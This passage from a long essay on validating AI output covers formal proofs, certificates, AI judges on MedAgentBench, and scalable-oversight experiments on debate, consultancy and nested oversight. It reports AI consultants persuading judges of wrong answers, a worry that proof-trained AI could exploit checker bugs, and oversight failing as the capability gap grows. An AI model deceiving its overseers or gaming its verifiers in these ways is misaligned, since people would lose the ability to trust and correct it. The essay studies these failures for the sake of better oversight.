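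Blinding works best in stages. The first reader and the system should reach their answers separately, as in ScreenTrustCAD and the German third-reader study, so that any disagreement is more informative. The adjudicator should then see both answers and the reasons for them in the same format, without being told which is the AI's. Warren and colleagues could not hide the source because the AI's boxes appeared on the images, but a hospital could redraw both sets of marks in one style. Knowing the source can still help, for example when the system ignores earlier scans, so the adjudicator can record a verdict first, then learn the source and note whether it changes the decision.

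Adjudicators should record a reason for every verdict, short enough that they will keep doing it. "Box in the wrong place" would call for a better system, "no change since the last scan" for a system that reads earlier images, and "nothing visible" perhaps for another test. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the practices of wargame umpires to the grading of AI systems, recommends logging the reason for each verdict, reporting disagreement between judges instead of averaging it away, and having someone who did not write the rules audit the log. These are sensible precautions, but the paper does not test whether logged reasons or outside audits improve the verdicts.

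The organization must also find out what happened in the cases where it overruled someone. The German consensus meeting dismissed about 800 of the AI's flags, and the study ended too soon to show how many of those women had cancer. Without long follow-up, an early detection that the panel dismisses looks the same as a false alarm. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) makes the same point about AI recalls that researchers at first count as false positives. Linking dismissed cases to a cancer registry costs little but takes years. Sending a random sample for a better test is faster. If 4% of dismissals are wrong, a sample of 200 would turn up about eight errors, enough to show that the true rate probably lies between 2% and 8%.

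Follow-up should cover disagreements settled in the system's favor as well as those settled in the reviewer's, and adjudicators should receive the results. It should also cover some cases in which nobody disagreed, because adjudication begins only when someone objects and so misses errors that the reviewer and the system share. For example, some of the physicists behind TheoPhysEval used AI tools to work out their solutions, so an error shared by the expert and the model would have counted as a correct answer.

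## Checks that do not rest on the reviewer's expertise

An error that the reviewer and the system share can survive any procedure that relies on their opinions. But some answers can be checked in a limited number of steps, even by a person who could never have found them, because finding an answer often means searching a huge number of candidates, while checking it means testing only one.

A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. Suppose a factory makes x crates of one product and y of another, and its limits on labour and machine time are 2x + y ≤ 10 and x + 3y ≤ 15. An AI system reports that the factory can make at most 7 crates, with x = 3 and y = 4. Anyone can confirm that this plan obeys both limits. To show that no plan does better, the system supplies a multiplier for each limit, 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Multiplying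 the limits by these numbers and adding the results gives x + y ≤ 7.

The manager now knows that the system has not overlooked a better plan. A lawyer cannot get that kind of assurance from reading an AI-written memo. But the multipliers don't show that 10 is the factory's real labour limit, and every method of checking leaves a similar question unanswered.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
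|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The answer solves the stated problem | Whether that is the right problem |
| Software tests | The output is right in the cases tested | Other cases, and requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Machine-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions | Whether those definitions and assumptions mean what people intended |
| Tracing a claim to its source | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and what the answer omits |
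| Independent reproduction | Someone else gets the same result | Mistakes in any method or data they share |
| Waiting for the outcome | What happened in this case | What would have happened otherwise |

*Automation and Validation*, an essay on checking AI output, describes the consistency check, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. A failed check proves that something is wrong, but passing gives little assurance that the answer is right, because accounts still balance if someone has booked a payment to the wrong customer.

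Software tests have a similar weakness. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used MedAgentBench, in which AI agents look up results and place orders in simulated patient records. In 38 runs, Ghafouri deleted a laboratory check that should have come before an order. The benchmark's tests passed all 38 because they covered the order but not whether the agent had a reason to place it.

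Reproducing a result requires more than the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a particular run for only 38%. Repeating a run also repeats any mistake in the method. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. Repeating the same synthesis and identification would not resolve those doubts, but a different measurement might.

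### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and source code, with no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

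In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody had to read the code, because it was in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take much more work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years.

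The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Computers can check the last three, but people have to check the first and look at what the proof assumes.

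*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the statement, which takes one line. In ordinary notation, it is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s = 1 or s = −2(n + 1) for some natural number n. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the values −2(n + 1) are the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

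A number theorist who knows these conventions can confirm the line in minutes without understanding any of the proof. The line and the definition of the zeta function it relies on belong to Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and experts had vetted both. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to make this proof easier.

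The assumptions matter because anyone can "prove" the hypothesis in Lean by declaring it an axiom. Sutherland listed the axioms behind Alpöge's theorem and found only the three standard ones that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on, including the axiom of choice.

A bug in Lean could still let a false proof through. Lean has had at least one such bug, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians. If developers train an AI to get its proofs accepted, it may learn to find these bugs. *Automation and Validation* understates the risk in that case, because it assumes that a false proof would have to exploit an unknown bug by chance.

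The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's own product helped check its proof. But nobody has to trust Claude Code, because Sutherland published the files, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the fastest check in under four minutes.

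### When the formal statement is not what was meant

Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

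Code can also prove a statement other than the one readers care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

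Checking the statement can itself be hard. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a type of algebraic structure. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that would make the statement false, but not against one that would make it weaker than intended.

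*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, tells readers to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes all the code. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning can be wider outside mathematics. *Automation and Validation* describes formally verified collision-avoidance software that its author looked into while working for Amazon's drone programme. The software was guaranteed to work if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude. Even if the proof was flawless, the software could fail in a gust of wind. A reviewer would need to know how drones fly to find that gap, because following the proof would not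 reveal it.

### A proved attack on lattice cryptography

Ten days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The company had used unreleased Claude models, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). The papers came with Lean proofs, but formal correctness does not show that the Lean theorems match every published claim, according to Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

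The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves very large instances of some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems in the same family, and most web browsers already support ML-KEM. Lean could not settle whether to keep using the standards.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the verdict of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results from Anthropic two weeks before publication. The group explains that the result concerns how an attack's running time grows with n, the size of each structured component of the lattice. If the number of components stays fixed, the running time is n^O(log n), which grows far more slowly than an exponential. But this notation omits constants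 that determine the running time at any particular size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(100·(log₂ n)²).

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^6,400 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 steps | 2^25,600 steps |

The new attack outperforms older ones at the larger size but is impractical at the smaller one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add components for more security. The panel estimated that the new attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against their smallest versions, so older attacks still take much less computation. This estimate is the panel's expert judgement, made partly with the help of AI models, and has not been proved.

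The cryptographers' advice also went beyond what anyone had proved. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, since they were more likely to expose data through a mistake in a rushed change than by waiting. The panel expected the attack to improve soon and recommended continuing the move to the new standards, but at the highest security level each application can support and with systems that allow quick replacement. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. All three agreed that the standards still held, but how far the attack can improve depends on research that nobody has done yet.

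Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack that works without a quantum computer. A failed search produces no proof that others can check, so the panel asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they put into each. With that information, other cryptographers could judge how much the failure means.

### A second AI as the checker

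Organizations increasingly use one AI system to check another. To test such checkers, Ghafouri took 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six AI judges assessed the correct and faulty runs separately. Ghafouri measured discrimination as the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of correct runs it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

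Judges that saw only the agent's final answer had a discrimination score of about 0, although they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Judges that saw the full run scored 0.75 on average. Much of this difference came from the patient records. Adding them to the list of the agent's actions raised discrimination by 0.39, and by 0.64 for errors in which the agent misreported a value, because judges without the records had nothing to compare the value with. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made judges worse at catching misreported values.

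The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored only about 0.85. If the judges had made mistakes independently at their individual rates, a vote of at least four of the six would have caught about 95% of the errors with almost no false alarms. The majority actually caught 87%, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. On misreported values, the average judge caught 49% and the majority only 35%. Some judges noticed that a value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

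A simple rule-based program added more than the extra judges did. The program alone caught 71% of the errors. Together, the program and the judges' majority vote caught 97%, about as many as expected if the two missed errors independently. The program had no rule for wrong medical codes and caught none of them, while the majority vote caught them all. The program caught 70% of the misreported values, twice as many as the majority vote did.

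The 97% figure probably overstates how well the combination works. Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct runs, so the program could not raise a false alarm on any of them. Even the best AI judge would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If one run in 100 were faulty, only a quarter of its warnings would be right. The judges were openly available models from 2025, and stronger ones would probably score higher, though they might still miss the same faults as each other.

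A different developer is not enough to make a checker independent, since these six judges came from three model families. Specialist training is not enough either, since a judge with medical training missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses while the others caught all nine. A second system is more likely to help if it uses different evidence or a different method, and if it judges the answer without access to the first system's reasoning. The organization should then test the second system on the first's known errors, since its overall accuracy doesn't show how many of these it would catch.

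### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes can reveal errors that the system, the reviewer and every expert missed, but they often arrive late. If a hospital waits three years to see which patients develop cancer, it may have stopped using the system by the time it learns how accurate it was.

An organization may also know the outcomes only of cases someone acted on. The doctors in Ningbo found about two dozen cancers, but that count can't be used to tell how many were among the roughly 1,100 alerts they dismissed. If only 1% of the dismissed patients have cancer, the doctors missed about 11 cases, nearly a third of all the cancers the system flagged.

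Acting on an answer can also change the outcome. If an AI system warns that a patient is about to develop a dangerous infection and the patient stays well after treatment, the treatment may have worked or the warning may have been false. A hospital can compare treated and untreated patients to find out how often such warnings are right, but it can't withhold treatment just to test the system.

### A scan, a contract clause and a legal strategy

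Ding and colleagues rank methods for verifying an AI's research, with formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical experiments, and human judgement and model opinion near the bottom. Most professional work can only be checked by methods well below the top, but different parts of the same answer can belong at different levels.

A biopsy can usually settle whether a spot the AI flags on a scan is cancer, though the needle can miss a small tumour. A clean reading is harder to check because there is nothing to biopsy, so the hospital has to rely on another kind of scan or wait to see whether cancer appears.

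A contract clause can be checked only in part. Suppose an AI system drafts a clause that charges 2% interest a month on late payments. Software can confirm that the contract defines every term the clause uses, and a lawyer can look up whether the law caps the rate. The lawyer can also work through examples, such as a disputed invoice or a payment due on a holiday. Like software tests, these examples reveal problems only in the situations the lawyer thinks of. The lawyer still has to judge whether a court would enforce the clause, and the parties will find out only if a dispute over it goes to court.

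A legal strategy, such as whether to settle or go to trial, is even harder to check. A lawyer can check the cases and deadlines it relies on, but no certificate can show that no other strategy would do better. If the client settles, nobody learns what would have happened at trial, and if the client goes to trial and loses, that may still have been the best strategy available. Even with clear wins and losses, a firm would need nearly 400 comparable cases for each of two strategies to have a good chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one.

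## What scalable-oversight experiments show about weaker judges

Some questions, such as whether a client should go to trial, can't be settled by a test or formal proof, so someone has to weigh the arguments. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker judge can reliably supervise a stronger AI system, often by having AI systems expose each other's mistakes. Most researchers in the field want to improve how developers train models. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve, and people can't tell true answers from plausible ones, the model learns to give plausible answers whether or not they are true. The experiments also measure how well people judge answers they could not have produced themselves, which is what validators do when they are less expert than the system.

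### Sandwiching

To test such a method, researchers need a question that the judge can't answer but someone else can. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts do a task with the AI's help, and researchers score their answers against the experts' answers. The method works if the non-experts come close to the experts and are confident only when they should be. The 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people chatted with a model before answering, was an early example.

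Sandwiching is practice for a time when no expert can supply the answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues acknowledge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that today's systems differ in many ways from future ones, so every experiment uses an imperfect substitute for the real gap between checker and system. The choice of substitute greatly affects the results.

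### Consultancy, debate and critique

In consultancy, a single AI, called the consultant, argues to a judge for one of two possible answers to a question. The researchers choose which answer it defends. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks questions, and after a few rounds the judge picks an answer. In most experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

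In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, then reads it and replies, and after a few rounds the judge picks a side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, expected it to favor the truth because they thought lying was harder than refuting a lie. A consultant can falsely claim that a contract has no termination clause, and the judge may never check. A debater who makes the same claim will lose if the opponent quotes the clause and the judge can recognize it as a termination clause.

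In critique, one AI answers the question, and another, which is not assigned a side, either agrees or points out a flaw. The judge checks the critique and then accepts or rejects the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

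### Judges who could not read the text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges hard questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters were either GPT-4 or people, many of them from New York University's debate team, who stood in for more capable future systems. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. In the human debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story.

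*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions and stronger AI debaters. The table gives human judges' accuracy in both experiments, where guessing would score 50%.

| Experiment | Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
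| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |

Judges in the second experiment scored 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate brought them close to the 89% that people had scored on such questions after reading the stories.

Consultancy failed mainly when the consultant was dishonest. In the first experiment, people who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of these mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers in 2023, and judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). That may be the only reason consultancy looked safer with GPT-4 than with people.

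Khan and colleagues tested the effect of more persuasive arguments by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. More persuasive debaters are also better at exposing their opponents' mistakes, but a consultant has no opponent to do this. If the same holds for people, someone who reviews a single system's recommendations will find the wrong ones harder to reject as the system becomes more persuasive.

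The 2023 experiment also scored the judges' confidence, using the rule

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says "50%" at once and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so they would have scored better by refusing to listen to the consultant. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have scored about −1.0 over the same number of rounds. The rest of the loss came from poorly judged confidence, since the rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

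### Why the hidden text mattered

The judges in these experiments lacked information but, as far as anyone knows, could use it once they had it. A debater who found the decisive sentence could show it to a judge who had never seen the story, and the judge could understand it without searching the full text. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotes, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

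In some professional work, the checker is missing a text. The lawyer whose AI-written memo omits Colorado's statute would learn of the omission if an opposing system quoted the statute. A radiologist looking at a scan flagged by REDMOD already has the whole image but can't see what the system detected in it. No quotation will help, because the radiologist lacks an ability rather than a text. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues on similar grounds that hiding a text is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability.

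Debate helped less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks. Carro and colleagues add that without hidden information, debate did little better than asking the judge to answer directly. It could do worse when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

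### When a critic helps a weak AI judge

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues offered an explanation for these mixed results. They showed AI judges a programming problem or visual puzzle along with a stronger model's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Neither the stronger model nor the critic had to argue for an answer it had assessed as wrong.

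Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a combined score for recognizing right and wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of repeating them. One of the unsuccessful judges worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

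A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, a critic helped more than a second consultant, so the gain came from having a critic rather than from the extra computation. The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish them as a rule. The more capable pairs were also the ones that benefited, so general ability could explain part of the pattern.

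In the successful pairs, the judge's catch rate rose by 7 to 10 points while its wrongful override rate stayed roughly flat. If the system is 95% accurate, a rise of just over half a point in the wrongful override rate would cancel the benefit of a 10-point rise in the catch rate.

Jiang and colleagues had the two systems cooperate. The systems start with different answers, identify the exact point on which they disagree, and may then revise their answers. Weaker AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Much of the gain comes from the systems agreeing on an answer before the judge sees it, since the judge usually accepts what they agree on. When they agree on a wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to notice. The method also assumes that both systems reason honestly, so it is better suited to combining the work of two reliable systems than to checking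 an unreliable one.

### Unfamiliar science and mistaken beliefs

Professionals usually have opinions to defend, unlike people judging a story they have never read. Two experiments tested people who started with beliefs about the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Their accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

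In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror molecules, which are reversed versions of the molecules in living things. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers hid no text from them. About half of the participants in each experiment began with a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft.

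| Experiment | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, before group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people) was statistically significant. The final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. This group also had more room to improve than the others, which began near 50%. The gap between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could be due to chance. The better evidence for debate is that accuracy rose in all four groups that read a debate, as it did in the COVID-19 experiment.

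Group discussion left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%. Carro and colleagues then recalculated the results as if small groups of judges had voted. With a simple majority, accuracy would have risen from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, it would have risen from 45.8% to 65.3%. If two judges choose one answer with a confidence of 40 out of 100 each and a third chooses the other with a confidence of 90, the first answer wins by simple majority, but the second wins the weighted vote by 90 to 80.

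Three judges who are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, reach the right majority verdict 65% of the time. Weighting verdicts by confidence helps only if confident judges are right more often, as they were here. Judges were right in 74% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, compared with 61% of all verdicts. These figures come from reanalysing individual answers, so nobody has yet shown that an organization would get the same gain from a standing panel.

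AI judges gave mixed results in the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help either. When copies of one model discussed a question, the majority tended to win whether it was right or wrong. Panels of seven mixing different models, however, improved from 58% to 64% when they discussed the question.

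Debate also gives the debaters a reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that an argument's style can shift people's verdicts in AI debates even when the evidence stays the same.

### Oversight across a wider gap

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. They used four games in which a weaker AI tries to oversee a stronger one, and measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rate chess players. In chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores.

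| Game | Oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. These rates come from a mathematical model of nested oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps in strength between the AIs make each stage easier but require more stages, each of which can fail. If each of five stages works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 59% of the time.

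No people took part in these games, so the percentages can't be used as catch rates for human reviewers. They suggest that a method's success at today's gap between checker and system is weak evidence that it will work at next year's gap.

### A guarantee based on repeated checks

Debate does not guarantee that a particular verdict is correct. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc worked out when a person could get such a guarantee. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and must pass a series of checks set by a weaker verifier. Computer scientists usually assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly, but Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption because their verifier is a person.

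Their guarantee depends on two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes, so the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Suppose an AI system has multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers) and a reviewer wants to check the product. The reviewer can multiply both the original matrices and the claimed product by a random column of zeros and ones, then compare the results. This takes far less arithmetic than repeating the full multiplication. If the product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so q is 0.5. If the reviewer performs each check correctly 98% of the time, a false claim passes one check at most 51% of the time. If the reviewer rejects the claim after any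 failed check, the limits over several rounds are as follows.

| Rounds | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

The table multiplies the single-round figures together. This would be valid if the rounds were independent, with a new random column each time and a reviewer whose mistakes in one round were unrelated to those in the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption is enough: both limits must hold in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. A tired or confused reviewer can violate even this weaker assumption. Suppose that 2% of reviewers misunderstand the procedure and pass everything, while the rest make no mistakes. Ten rounds would then let through about 2.1% of false claims instead of 0.1%, and adding more rounds would never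 bring this below 2%.

More rounds also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected. If the system is right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers will include 50 errors. Five rounds catch at least 48 of them but may also reject up to 91 of the 950 correct answers. That is acceptable if a rejection only means repeating the work.

Several small checks can still be safer than one large one. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who checks a claim by multiplying the matrices directly makes a mistake about 6% of the time, so a false claim could pass that often. Five random checks that take the same total effort lower that limit to about 3%. But these figures depend on assumed levels of mental effort, and if direct multiplication is only half as demanding as assumed, it also meets the target. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of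 an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

Outside mathematics, q, the chance that a given check would expose a flaw, is the harder number to find. An organizer who checks a random requirement in a conference schedule knows the chance of finding a conflict. If one requirement in 100 fails, each random draw has a 1% chance of revealing it, and even a perfect reviewer would need 299 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking all 100 would be quicker. For a legal strategy or a business forecast, nobody knows how often a given question would expose a flaw. Even after the system gives good answers to ten searching questions, a reviewer may have no basis for calculating the remaining risk.

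### How much carries over to the workplace

Zhang and colleagues point out that a validator who reads one system's recommendation is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy experiment. The validator can ask follow-up questions, but the same system answers them and no opponent corrects it. The poor results for consultancy are therefore more relevant to ordinary review than the better results for debate. The consultancy results may exaggerate the danger, because employers don't instruct their systems to defend wrong answers. But a system that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one may defend it just as fluently, without the clumsiness that showed when GPT-4 was arguing for a wrong answer. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, consultants defended their own answers and still made judges more inclined to approve answers in general.

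#### How often the system is wrong

The experiments had consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, while organizations mostly use systems that are usually right. Human consultants fooled judges in 40% of the cases where they defended the wrong answer. Since judges were right 74% of the time overall, they must have rejected about 12% of the right answers, assuming an even split between honest and dishonest consultants. At those rates, review would improve a system's accuracy only if it was below about 83%, and would reduce an accuracy of 95% to about 87%.

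Judges who knew that the system was 95% accurate would presumably reject fewer answers. But under the signal-detection model used earlier, judges with this ability who maximized their accuracy would catch only about one error in eleven.

Debate does not remove this problem. Suppose the system that is right 95% of the time debates an opponent before a judge who picks the correct side 84% of the time, whether or not the system is right. In 1,000 debates, the judge will rule against the system 42 times when it is wrong and 152 times when it is right, so the system is still right in 78% of the debates it loses. An organization that always accepted the judge's verdict would cut accuracy from 95% to 84%. It would do better to test the answer further whenever the system loses, since those 194 debates include 42 of the system's 50 errors.

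#### Questions with known answers

The researchers already knew the answer to every question in these experiments, and the judge nearly always had to choose between two statements or decide whether an answer was right or wrong. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers had all answered correctly and found unambiguous. When a question comes with two answers, the judge also knows the main alternative. A lawyer reviewing a memo has no list of possible answers, and the best strategy may be one that neither the lawyer nor the system has thought of. If two systems debate whether to settle or go to trial, the lawyer may pick the stronger argument without learning that mediation would have been better than either.

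#### Who the judges were

Most of the human judges were lay people, and it is hard to predict how professionals would compare. Radiologists or lawyers can recognize bad arguments that a crowd worker would accept, but they may be slower to change their minds because they have established views and a reputation to protect. The experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar science suggest that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the participants had little at stake. Some of the judges were also unusually well prepared. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 with the best verdicts and explanations, while employers normally choose validators for their knowledge of the subject rather than their skill at judging arguments.

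#### Confidence and time

The findings on confidence are the most encouraging for workplaces. In one set of debates run by Khan and colleagues, the judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts and were right in 94% of those. Their overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that they were right in about 77% of the rest. A validator whose confidence tracked accuracy that well could send the less confident third for further checks. But the 2023 judges were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure, in both debates and consultancies, and those are the verdicts an organization is most likely to act on without further checks.

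Judging arguments also takes time. Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than 1,000 hours choosing between two answers about a short story 6,476 times, averaging more than nine minutes per verdict. At that pace, a validator would need more than 150 hours to review 1,000 recommendations, and most professional recommendations take longer to understand than a question about a short story.

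## Designing the validator's role in an organization

Few organizations can spend as long on every AI answer as the judges in the debate experiments did, so they have to decide which parts of the work need a person and who that person should be. The phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to guide this decision because it covers at least five jobs, and someone who does one well may be unable to do another.

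| Job | What it requires | Can someone less accurate than the system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking evidence: comparing claims with their sources | Access to the sources and enough training to read them | Usually, but not for omissions |
| Measuring error rates: grading a random sample of answers | A reference standard that exposes the system's errors | Only with the help of such a standard |
| Escalating: sending doubtful cases to someone else | Knowing the signs of a doubtful case and one's own limits | Yes, if the signs are visible |
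| Adjudicating: choosing between conflicting answers | Telling right from wrong in the disputed cases | Only if the evidence makes the dispute easy to judge |
| Bearing responsibility: answering for the decision | Authority to refuse, and the time and information to use it | Yes, for the choices they control |

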